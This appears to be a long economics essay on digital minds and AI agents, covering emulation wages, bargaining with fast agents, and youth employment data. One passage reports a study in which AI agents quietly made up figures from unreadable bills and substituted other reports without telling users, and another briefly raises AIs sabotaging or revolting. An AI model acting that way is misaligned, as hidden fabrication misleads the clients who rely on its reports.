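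Selling access to a protected model can also weaken the protection, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable notes that distillation may bring Anthropic revenue in the short term while leaving investors unsure how long it will last. A developer that refused to sell access would keep the secret for longer but would have to make money by using the model itself.

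### Minds that own themselves

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) explains why self-ownership might not make emulations rich. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more copies of her should exist. She agrees to make a copy if she expects it to find its life worth living, even if the copy must borrow the money for its hardware.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $40,000 a year. The copy needs $10,000 for hardware and would be content with $5,000 to spend on itself, so it could pay a lender up to $25,000 a year. Making more copies remains profitable until the wage falls to $15,000. Most emulations might refuse to live like this, but Hanson argues that a few willing ones could bring down the wage for everyone, as long as there were too many of them to agree to keep it high. Many of the previous lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large share of working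 lawyers would be copies of one person.

Clients would gain most from the lower wages, though lenders could do well while wages were still falling. Hanson expects lenders to look for capable people with unusually "pliable" values, because such people would be the most likely to repay. He doesn't think poverty is necessarily bad for the copies, because a person who makes many copies evidently prefers many poorer lives to one richer life.

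A family of copies could try to keep its wages up by limiting its numbers, much as a software company charges more than the cost of one more copy. This works only if no other family is nearly as good. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive families, which he calls clans, to earn most of the wages. The first few people to become emulations might do especially well, because they would have more experience than later ones.

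Hanson also expects faster emulations to have more wealth and higher status. At the same pay per subjective hour, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would earn 1,000 times as much per calendar year as one at human speed. It would also need about 1,000 times as much hardware, so higher pay alone would not make it richer in any useful sense. But if both minds saved one cent of every dollar, the faster one would save 1,000 times as much per calendar year. It would have less reason to save, though, because it would wait 1,000 subjective years for one year's interest.

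Low wages would also remove most of the profit from owning emulations as slaves. An owner who took the whole wage of $11,001 would keep only $1,001 after paying for the hardware. At a wage of $40,000, the owner would keep $30,000, so the temptation would be greatest early on, while trained emulations were still rare and wages were high. Hanson treats the small profit as a reason to expect little slavery, but $1,001 from each of a million copies would still be about a billion dollars a year.

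### What a digital mind could bargain with

A digital mind could bargain for a share of the gain if its owner would lose something when it refused to work. It would have the most leverage if nobody else could do the job, or if it alone knew something important. Speed weakens the leverage that comes from private knowledge, because a replacement can learn the same things quickly. If an emulation had spent ten working weeks with a client's files, another running at 50x could read them in eight hours, for about $400 if thinking costs $1 per subjective hour. The exception is knowledge from events that nobody can repeat, such as a private conversation with the client.

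Backups weaken the emulation's bargaining position further. If the owner had saved its state the night before, restoring it would lose at most a day's learning. The backup would have the same values, so it would probably refuse the same demand. But the owner could restore it repeatedly and try a different offer each time, and no copy would remember the earlier offers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that exact copies would allow experiments to find a mind's psychological weaknesses, which someone could then exploit in every copy.

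Copies could also use their similarity to bargain. If one refuses an unfair demand, the others are likely to refuse for the same reasons, so a clan might organise a strike more easily than human workers could. Hanson expects clans to negotiate on behalf of their members. But even a perfectly united clan could raise its wage only until another clan or an AI system became cheaper.

A mind could lose all its bargaining power if someone stole a copy of it. *If Uploads Come First* warns that a person who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. The person's skill would then no longer be scarce. Hanson adds in the Gizmodo interview that even a credible threat to steal and torture a copy could give someone great power over the original. He imagines emulations protecting themselves with strong encryption, or living in bodies whose skulls self-destruct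 if anyone breaks in.

### Would owners choose docile minds?

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing *The Age of Em* on Econlib in 2016, doubted that emulations would bargain much. Hanson often predicts their behaviour from how people usually behave, yet he expects companies to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan asked why companies wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve an employer without complaint.

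Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't threaten emulations with pain. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it motivates workers poorly. Caplan replied that free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. An emulation that could neither leave nor end its own life would be closer to the scientists' position. In the comments below the review, Hanson told a reader that control "isn't always so easy", citing shareholders' limited control over public companies.

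Caplan and Hanson agree on more than the review suggests, since Hanson had predicted in 1994 that lenders would favour pliable people. They disagree about how much other qualities would count. Hanson expects the most-copied people to be as exceptional as billionaires and Olympic champions, and to promote themselves and ask directly for what they want. Suppose a docile tax adviser did work worth $95,000 and a more assertive one did work worth $100,000. If competition had already pushed wages down to $11,001, docility could save the owner at most about $1,000 in pay, which wouldn't make up for the $5,000 of lost work. If the assertive adviser had a rare skill and could demand $40,000, the owner would do better with the docile one. Owners might also choose docile minds for other reasons, such as a lower risk of sabotage or revolt.

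Developers can train an AI to have the disposition they want, rather than search for a docile person. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, but they see why its agreement might then mean little. They propose, very tentatively, that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it. They add that consent is not enough protection if someone has engineered it, or if one unusually compliant mind copies itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

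They also suggest that some AIs may be owed payment. An AI whose goals turned out to be dangerous might deserve compensation for the restrictions people placed on it for safety, and a well-behaved one might deserve a share of the great benefits it brought. Developers could save copies of early systems and pay them later, when it was safe. Saving the copies could be cheap, but a stored mind can't enforce the promise, so payment would depend on the developer or on a law binding the developer's successors.

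Governments could also set minimum wages for digital minds. Hanson warns that the further the minimum rose above the market wage, the harder businesses would try to evade it with hidden copies. With a market wage of $11,001 and a minimum of $50,000, each hidden copy would save its employer about $39,000 a year. Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcing such laws might require governments to monitor what happens inside privately owned computers.

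Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the law may need to limit a digital mind's freedom to sell the skills it embodies, which would reduce its bargaining power. Without a limit, a single copy could supply a competitor with everything a developer had paid to create, and developers would have less reason to train new minds. With one, a digital tax adviser would have the right to refuse work but could not take its training to a better employer.

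## What happens to human jobs and wages?

If a million trained copies have brought the price of a digital tax adviser down to $11,001 a year, a human who does the same work can't charge much more. But cheap tax advice could raise other people's wages. A builder who no longer spends evenings on tax returns can take on more houses, and will need more bricklayers and roofers.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if making one cheaper reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases demand. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* points out that a computer can be both. It substitutes for the person whose job it takes over but complements everyone in other jobs, because each job is worth more when the others are done well. So far, machines seem to have mostly raised the demand for human work. Hanson mentions a common comparison with horses, which became more useful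 when people built carriages and much less useful when they built cars.

### How the cost of software limits pay

An employer who can buy the same work from software won't pay a person more than the software costs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, puts the limit as a formula:

highest wage = compute needed to do the same work × price of compute

Suppose software needs 30,000 tokens to do what a translator does in an hour. At $40 per million tokens, the software costs $1.20, which limits what an employer would pay the translator for that hour. If checking the software's translation costs another $5, and the translator's work needs no checking, the limit rises to $6.20. An 80% price cut, like the one OpenAI made for GPT-5.6 Luna, would reduce the token cost to 24 cents and lower the limit, even though the translator was as good as before.

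The limit applies to a kind of work, not a person, so the translator could earn more by moving to work that software needs more compute to do. The limit also holds only if the employer can get enough compute. When compute is scarce, its price rises, and so does the limit.

### Comparative advantage with plentiful compute

Suppose software can write either 100 reports or 20 patient care plans per compute-hour, while a person can write one report or one care plan an hour. The software is more productive at both, but each care plan uses computing time that could have produced five reports. A person gives up only one report to write a care plan, so people have a comparative advantage in care plans.

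Each patient needs one report and one care plan, and each day there are 1,000 person-hours and 10 compute-hours. Working separately, the people could serve 500 patients and the software 167. If the people write only care plans and the software writes only reports, together they can serve 1,000 patients, or 50% more. If they trade at a price of three reports per care plan, the people end up with enough of both for 750 patients and the software's owners with enough for 250, so each side also gets 50% more than before. Any price between one and five reports per care plan would leave both sides better off than working alone.

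Now suppose compute grows to 1,000 hours a day. If the software still wrote only reports, it would produce 100,000 of them, but people would write only 1,000 care plans to go with them. Its owners do better by using 175 hours for reports and 825 for care plans. With the people's 1,000 care plans, this serves 17,500 patients. The people still write only care plans, but now fewer than 6% of them.

Because software now makes both documents, its costs determine their relative price. A care plan trades for exactly five reports, and a person-hour is worth one twentieth of a compute-hour. If a compute-hour costs $2, the wage is $0.10 an hour. Restrepo notes that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a large enough country makes both goods instead of specialising and sets their relative price.

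People in this example always have something to sell, but they may not earn enough to live on. A 12-hour day earns $1.20, which is too little if a day's food costs $3. They are still better off than before in terms of documents, since an hour's work now buys both documents for 0.83 patients instead of 0.75. Whether they can live on their wages depends on whether cheap compute also lowers the price of food and housing, which both require land and energy that other buyers want.

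The wage also depends on how good software is at the person's best job. If better software wrote 200 reports per compute-hour, the wage would stay at $0.10, but if it wrote 40 care plans instead of 20, the wage would halve.

### The cost of waiting for a slow partner

Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses Restrepo's paper using the familiar comparison between people and ants. A far more capable mind might trade with much weaker ones because its time always has other uses, but only if the trade saves it more time than it takes.

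In the example, software can write a care plan in three minutes for ten cents. If explaining the case to a person and checking their work also takes three minutes of compute, the hospital has no reason to hire the person, even if they work for free. The person also takes an hour, so the patient waits 57 minutes longer. If that delay costs the hospital more than ten cents, the delay alone makes free human work more expensive than the software.

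If the software were an emulation, its owner might also be paying for hardware that sat idle during that hour. The owner could avoid that expense by giving the emulation other work, but the project would still be delayed. Fast minds would therefore probably give people large, separate assignments that weren't urgent, rather than ask for their help every few minutes.

### Work that people want from other people

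Speed is worth little when the customer is buying someone's time. A babysitter who thinks 50 times as fast still has to stay until the parents come home. Concert audiences don't want the pianist to finish sooner, and many would not accept a machine in the pianist's place.

Economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France have scored French occupations from 0 to 100 by how much of their work generative AI could do. According to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, accounting staff score 99 and childminders score 1. A low score can mean that the job needs human contact or just that it needs physical work, which a language model can't do. Robots could do the physical work, but they couldn't replace the human contact.

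Hanson suggests that being served by a real person may carry status. If customers keep spending a fixed share of income on such services, human wages can grow with the economy. Even if the share of output going to human workers fell from 25% to 5%, a tenfold rise in output per person would double the average wage. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add that society may choose to keep some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

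Restrepo is more sceptical. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He also doubts that parents would refuse a better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. He thinks enough compute could make up for what a machine lacks, which would cap wages even in these jobs.

His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It is weaker for a concert or a religious service, where the person may be part of what the customer wants. Compute can't supply that, so the wage limit doesn't apply. But people who lose other jobs would also look for this work, and competition from them would hold down its pay.

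### Three models of growth and wages

Hanson's model covers both emulations and AI systems. Korinek and Suh model artificial general intelligence (AGI), as does Restrepo. They define AGI as AI that can do all the work people do.

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Machines can fill almost any job, and computer prices keep falling | They rise while computers do few jobs, then fall with computer prices |
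| Korinek and Suh | Human tasks either have a maximum difficulty or don't, and investment takes time to catch up with automation | They keep rising, collapse, or collapse and recover |
| Restrepo | Enough compute can do any task, and compute grows without limit | They settle at or below the cost of the compute that could replace the worker |

In Hanson's simplest model, a machine intelligence is a perfect substitute for a worker. While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough to compete with people, wages match the cost of using a machine and fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, wages do too, and may drop below what a person needs to live. Economic growth speeds up from 4.3% to 45% a year, because the number of workers no longer depends on births.

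In a second version, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Hanson considers a case where the human advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year. He calculates that machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. Over that time, the human advantage in the next jobs to be automated would triple, but computer prices would fall to a quarter, so wages would fall by 25% while output per person more than doubled. Wages could keep rising only if there were always harder jobs in which the human advantage was even larger.

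In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. When machines take over a task, output rises, which tends to raise wages, but the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Investment in more machines raises wages again, because human work becomes scarce relative to what machines produce. With the numbers in their simulations, wages grow faster as automation speeds up, until machines are taking over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Beyond that rate, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages eventually stop growing.

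In their "business as usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year without ever finishing, and wages and output both grow by roughly 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, machines quickly take over most tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

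These results assume that people can build more of everything except workers. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, which accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may never be worth automating because people will do it for low wages.

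Wages stop growing with the economy, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. In the care-plan example, the workers' 1,000 hours are worth 50 compute-hours. Workers get 4.8% of all income when there are 1,000 compute-hours and 0.5% when there are 10,000, though they could still be earning ten cents an hour.

Restrepo also shows why some workers might lose income suddenly. If compute is plentiful but developers are still working out how to automate each task, people with the last skills that machines lack can earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as a model learns those skills. Machines take over more gradually if compute is the scarce resource, so workers have time to move to other work.

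Korinek and Suh's simulations can end in a wage collapse, yet Restrepo proves that total wages will be higher with AGI than before it. The results conflict mostly because they assume different starting points. Restrepo starts with an economy that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh start with one like today's, where machines already do 61% of tasks and make the remaining human work more valuable. With their numbers, full automation would cut wages by almost two thirds, to the level of an economy with no automation. Restrepo's proof therefore doesn't show that wages will stay above today's.

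The proof also depends on a thought experiment in which some workers leave for a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. They could do that only if they had land and energy, but owners of data centres might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts this exception but expects AGI to help expand the supply of such resources.

*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* challenges the assumption that machines are perfect substitutes for people. If people and machines remain even slightly complementary, wages can be high even when workers' share of income is low. Suppose output equals (√K + √L)², where K is the amount of machine work and L is the number of workers. With one worker, increasing K from 100 to 10,000 raises the wage from 11 to 101, while the worker's share of income falls from 9% to 1%. The theory alone can't settle whether wages will rise or fall, because it's hard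 to know in advance how customers in such an economy will feel about human work.

### AI agents and people on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares people with four AI agents on 16 tasks, such as analysing stock data and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task.

On tasks that both agents and freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

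Some failures were hard to notice. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports a user had supplied, so it used different reports it found online. The freelancers often did more than the instructions required, such as making web pages that also worked on phones and tablets.

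Unreliable work raises the wage limit. A client could try the agent first and hire a person only if it failed, so the most that the client would pay a person to do the task from the start is:

highest price for a person = (agent's cost + cost of checking) ÷ agent's success rate

If the agent costs $2.39, checking costs $5 and half the attempts succeed, the limit is $14.78. At a 90% success rate, it falls to $8.21. An agent that hides its failures costs more to check, which protects the freelancer's income but wastes the client's money.

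The agents in this study were 2025 models, and today's are much stronger. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI systems matched or beat professionals in nearly half of comparisons. The best agent in the 2026 *Continual Learning Exam* passed a similar share of the exam's office assignments, but the tasks differ too much for the two results to show a trend.

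Wang and colleagues also found that freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it. Those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and repair the results. However, the slowdown is based on about three cases, since only about a quarter of the 48 freelancers' workflows involved AI, and freelancers handed over the whole task in a quarter of those. In a trial where a person and an agent shared the work, the person found the right files when the agent got stuck. The agent then did the analysis correctly and finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

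### Employment in 2026

AI can reduce employment by replacing workers or increase it by making them more productive. According to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), researchers can't yet determine the total effect, partly because companies still use AI only modestly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Since November 2022, employment had grown by about 6% across their sample and by about 4% in the most AI-exposed fifth of jobs.

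Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and base pay hardly changed. Stable pay doesn't necessarily contradict the wage limit, because an employer may not offer a job at all if a beginner's work is worth less than the usual starting salary.

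The kind of knowledge a job requires also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the same research, that employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but rose among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice. A model can learn the first kind from text, but much of the second, including what employees know about their own company, may never have been written down.

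Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies and computer jobs.

The Banque de France and HEC Paris found a similar pattern in October. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed French occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts in a year, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. Hiring of young software developers and engineers fell by 42%. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that the gap between exposed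 and unexposed occupations was 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties but only 3.8 for those over 50.

Fewer young people also left permanent jobs in the exposed occupations, so the fall in hiring partly reflects lower turnover. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that companies using AI intensively had no statistically significant fall in total employment compared with others. The researchers didn't measure how intensively companies used AI until early 2026, after the hiring gaps had appeared, so they couldn't establish cause. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

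In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' November article *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, although workers in those occupations weren't losing or leaving jobs more often than others.

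None of these studies isolates the effect of speed or memory. They compare occupations by whether AI could do the work or whether workers use it, and these measures don't distinguish a fast model from a slow one, or an agent that remembers past work from one that starts afresh. Most of the period they cover predates the fast services now on sale. Anthropic's fast mode, for example, came out a month before the French hiring data end. To measure the effect of speed on jobs, researchers would need to compare similar companies that used the same model at different speeds. For memory, they could let agents at some companies access their past work, withhold it from agents at others, and compare how many people each group of companies hired.

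## Does the faster or better-informed side get the better bargain?

The cost of software limits what an employer will pay a person, and the person's other offers limit how little they will accept. The two sides have to bargain over pay between those limits. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house whose owner would accept as little as £50,000 and whose buyer would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the £20,000 difference is the surplus they have to divide.

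### What it costs to refuse an offer

The standard model of haggling comes from a 1982 paper by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. Whoever receives a proposal can accept it or make a counter-offer some time later. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but both sides would rather have their money sooner. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that under fairly general conditions this game has only one equilibrium in which nobody relies on threats they wouldn't carry out. In this equilibrium, the opening proposal gives the other side exactly what it could get by refusing, so the other side accepts immediately.

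To study a fast mind, we need a version in which the two sides take different amounts of time to reply. Let r be a side's discount rate and D the time it takes to make a counter-offer. Side 1 gets a share x when it makes the proposal, and side 2 gets a share y when it does. If side 2 refuses a proposal, it has to wait D2 before it can propose y, which costs it a fraction r2D2 of that share. Side 1 therefore offers it:

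1 − x = y × (1 − r2D2)

By the same reasoning, side 2 offers side 1:

1 − y = x × (1 − r1D1)

Solving the two equations for x, and ignoring a term that is tiny when replies are quick, gives:

side 1's share = r2D2 ÷ (r1D1 + r2D2)

Each refusal reduces the value of a side's share by the fraction rD. The side that loses a smaller fraction by refusing gets more. The side that proposes first also has a small advantage, but it disappears as reply times shrink.

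Experiments with people support the part of the theory about patience. In *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022), subjects exchanged offers quickly, but each disagreement delayed payment by a week or a month. Random assignment made some subjects effectively more patient than others, and the study found that patience was a significant source of bargaining power.

### Three ways to be ten times faster

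If the seller of the house is a digital mind ten times faster than the buyer, the result depends on what the extra speed changes.

| What is ten times faster | Seller's share | Price of the house |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seller's replies | 10/11 | £68,182 |
| Only the seller's impatience | 1/11 | £51,818 |
| Both | 1/2 | £60,000 |

If only the replies are faster, D1 is a tenth of D2. Suppose both sides lose 1% of the value with each day of delay, and the buyer takes a day to reply while the seller takes 2.4 hours. The buyer then loses 1% by refusing an offer, and the seller loses 0.1%. With a bigger difference in speed, the seller would come close to making all the offers. Binmore and colleagues note that models in which only one side makes offers give that side all the bargaining power.

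The seller could also be an emulation that discounts by subjective time. If it runs at 10x speed, it experiences ten subjective years per calendar year, so its discount rate per calendar year is ten times the buyer's. If the two sides exchange one letter a day, the emulation's speed makes each day seem longer without shortening the time between offers, and the emulation gets 1/11 of the surplus.

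If the emulation can also reply ten times faster, it loses ten times as much per day from each refusal, but for a tenth as long. The two effects cancel, and the sides split the surplus equally.

### An agent that works for a person

An AI agent that sells a house for its owner should use the owner's discount rate. The owner receives the money and lives at human speed, so the agent has no reason to be less patient than the owner. In theory, the agent should get the 10/11 share.

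A faster agent's advantage shrinks if its user has to approve the deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes an AI agent that had bargained an opening offer of $20 up to $41, which the other side had twice called its closing offer. The agent still had 21 actions left, but it stopped to ask its user whether to accept, push a little further or hold out for more. If the user takes a day to answer, the other side waits a day for a reply.

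The other side can also use an agent. Anthropic's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as fast as its standard service. If that made replies 2.5 times as fast, then under the formula, a seller using fast mode would get 71% of the surplus against a buyer on standard service. The seller would make an extra £4,286 on the house at very little cost. But if the buyer paid for fast mode too, they would split the surplus equally again and both would have a higher bill.

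The formula probably doesn't apply to such quick exchanges, though. Binmore and colleagues point out that if the sides can divide money only into whole cents, and waiting another round costs less than a cent, any division can be an equilibrium. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a delay on the £20,000 surplus costs a penny after about two and a half minutes. Two agents that reply within seconds would therefore lose less than a penny by refusing an offer, even if one was much faster. Binmore and colleagues don't think this matters much for people, who usually judge small sums of money more precisely than small delays, but it seems more serious for software.

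When a person who takes a day to reply bargains with an agent that takes a second, the formula gives the person only 23 pence of the £20,000. In experiments, people often reject very small shares even when refusing leaves them with nothing, so a seller's agent that offered 23 pence would probably lose the sale.

### When waiting has other costs

Besides impatience, bargainers have a reason to settle quickly because negotiations might break down. Another buyer might turn up, or the seller might change their mind. Binmore and colleagues add the rate of breakdown to each side's discount rate. Suppose the ordinary discount rate is 10% a year and negotiations break down about once a month, leaving both sides with nothing.

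| What is ten times faster | Share with impatience only | Share with monthly breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the replies | 91% | 91% |
| Only the impatience | 9% | 48% |
| Both | 50% | 90% |

When a deal is likely to break down within the month, patient and impatient bargainers worry about it almost equally, so impatience matters much less. But slow replies still give the deal more time to fail, so an emulation that discounts by subjective time would get a 90% share instead of half. Replying faster cancels out the emulation's faster impatience only when impatience is the main reason to avoid delay, which may not be the case in a busy market.

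An emulation that rents its hardware by the hour could be in a much weaker position. Binmore and colleagues also consider bargainers who pay a fixed cost for each period of delay. Suppose two emulations are dividing $1,000 and make offers an hour apart. One rents hardware at $1 an hour and the other, running at 10x, pays $10. If the cheaper one makes the first offer, it gets the whole $1,000. If the more expensive one goes first, it gets only $1, which is what an hour's wait costs the other. Real bargains are unlikely to be this one-sided, but the cost of waiting gives the owner of a fast emulation another reason to find it other work while it waits. The problem doesn't arise for AI models that customers pay for by the token.

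A slow bargainer can protect itself with a good alternative. If the formula gives the slow buyer 1/11 of the £20,000 surplus, or £1,818, another house that would leave the buyer £1,000 better off makes no difference, because the buyer couldn't credibly threaten to walk away. An alternative worth £8,000 guarantees the buyer £8,000 and leaves the fast seller at most £12,000. People who negotiate with fast agents might therefore gain more by getting a second quote than by replying sooner.

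### Choosing when to reply

In Rubinstein's model, the sides take turns making offers. *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers* (Perry and Reny, 1993) lets both sides make offers whenever they like, except that each has to wait a fixed time after its own offer before making another. If both can react almost instantly, they reach the same kind of efficient agreement as in Rubinstein's model. If reacting takes time, agreement can be delayed, and the possible delay grows with the reaction time. Two fast minds could therefore both benefit from their speed by agreeing sooner, even if neither got a larger share.

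Bargainers sometimes choose to wait. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) models a seller who doesn't know how much the buyer values the goods. A buyer who would gain little from the deal loses less by waiting than a keen one, so a buyer can delay to signal that they don't value the goods highly. Such delays don't disappear when the minimum time between offers becomes very short, so faster minds would not necessarily reach agreement faster.

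How long someone takes to reply can also reveal what they want. Konovalov and Krajbich found in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* that buyers were slower to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up a larger gain. A seller could infer from a slow refusal that the price was nearly acceptable. An AI agent could time thousands of people's replies to the millisecond and learn what the pauses mean, while sending all its own replies after exactly ten seconds. Without a fixed delay, an agent might reveal information too, since current models often reason for longer over difficult decisions.

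### Committing first

A bargainer can also gain by giving up the freedom to compromise. If the seller of the house makes it impossible to accept less than £69,000, the buyer still gains £1,000 by agreeing to that price and gets nothing by refusing. Muthoo explains that a commitment gives a bargainer more power when breaking it would hurt the bargainer more, which is why a government might make public promises to its voters before trade talks. But a person who calls an offer final can usually make another, and Binmore and colleagues, following the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often make binding commitments.

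Committing to a minimum price might be easier with software. An owner could give an agent a fixed minimum, show the buyer the agent's instructions and prevent anyone from changing them until the next day. The owner's absence, which slows the agent down when it needs approval, would then strengthen the agent's bargaining position. But if the owner could secretly send new instructions, the buyer would have no reason to believe the commitment.

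A faster agent could commit first, but that helps only if the other side finds out before making its own commitment. If the seller's agent commits to accepting at least £69,000 and, in the same second, the buyer's agent commits to paying at most £51,000, there is no sale and both owners lose. Binmore and colleagues describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which both sides can back down from their commitments but face an uncertain penalty for doing so. Bargaining in this model can still end in deadlock, and a larger penalty doesn't necessarily make deadlock less likely. Very fast agents might reach deadlock more often, because they could all commit before reading each other's messages.

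### When a longer memory doesn't help

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson published a result about memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets five.

Suppose your opponent's choice depends only on what happened in the previous round. Press and Dyson showed that any average score you could get with a long memory, you could also get with a rule that looks back only one round. Because your opponent ignores everything earlier, the long-run result depends only on how often you cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and a one-round rule can reproduce those frequencies.

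A player who remembers only the last round can exploit one who remembers every round. In one example, the exploiter cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the last round, 1/2 if only the exploiter did, 7/26 if only the other player did, and 0 if neither did. Over a long game, the exploiter's gain above one point per round will be three times the other player's. The other player's best response is always to cooperate, which gives them 1.91 points per round and the exploiter 3.73. Remembering every earlier round doesn't help them do better against this fixed rule.

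The exploiter's opponent could refuse to cooperate at all, which would limit both players to one point. Refusing makes sense only if the exploiter might give up the rule. The situation then becomes a bargaining problem like those above, in which patience and commitment matter more than memory.

Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in 1993 that, in games between simple machines, a larger memory gives a machine a substantial advantage only if it has exponentially more internal states than its opponent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A machine with 100 states could choose a random pattern of 100 heads and tails and repeat it. There are about 10^30 such patterns, and an opponent with ten times as many states would gain almost nothing, because it couldn't keep track of enough of the pattern to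 identify it.

This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. A memory of 100 bits, enough to record 100 coin tosses, has more than 10^30 possible states. Any cheap computer could therefore learn the small machine's pattern and win every later round. But if the smaller player were also a computer with gigabytes of memory and chose its moves at random, ten times as much memory would give the other side very little advantage.

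The two results are compatible. Once a player knows the opponent's rule, a short memory may be enough for the best possible reply, but a longer memory helps the player discover the rule in the first place. It would therefore help most against people with regular habits, such as a client who always agrees to a higher price just before a deadline.

### Remembering what a customer paid

A seller can profit from memory with a simple strategy. Suppose an adviser sells one consultation a month for two months. Half the clients would pay up to $100 each time, and the other half up to $60. An adviser who keeps no records does best by charging everyone $60, which brings in $120 per client over the two months.

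An adviser with records could charge $100 in the first month and see who pays. In the second month, the adviser charges those clients $100 again and the rest $60. Revenue averages $50 per client in the first month and $80 in the second, or $130 in total. Clients who would pay $100 used to keep $40 of the value each month, but now keep nothing.

This works only if clients don't expect it. A client who knows about the records can refuse to pay $100 in the first month, buy for $60 in the second, and save $40. To get that client to buy immediately, the adviser would have to lower the first price to $60. At that price, everyone would buy, and the adviser would learn nothing about who would pay more. The adviser would again earn $120 per client, even with perfect records.

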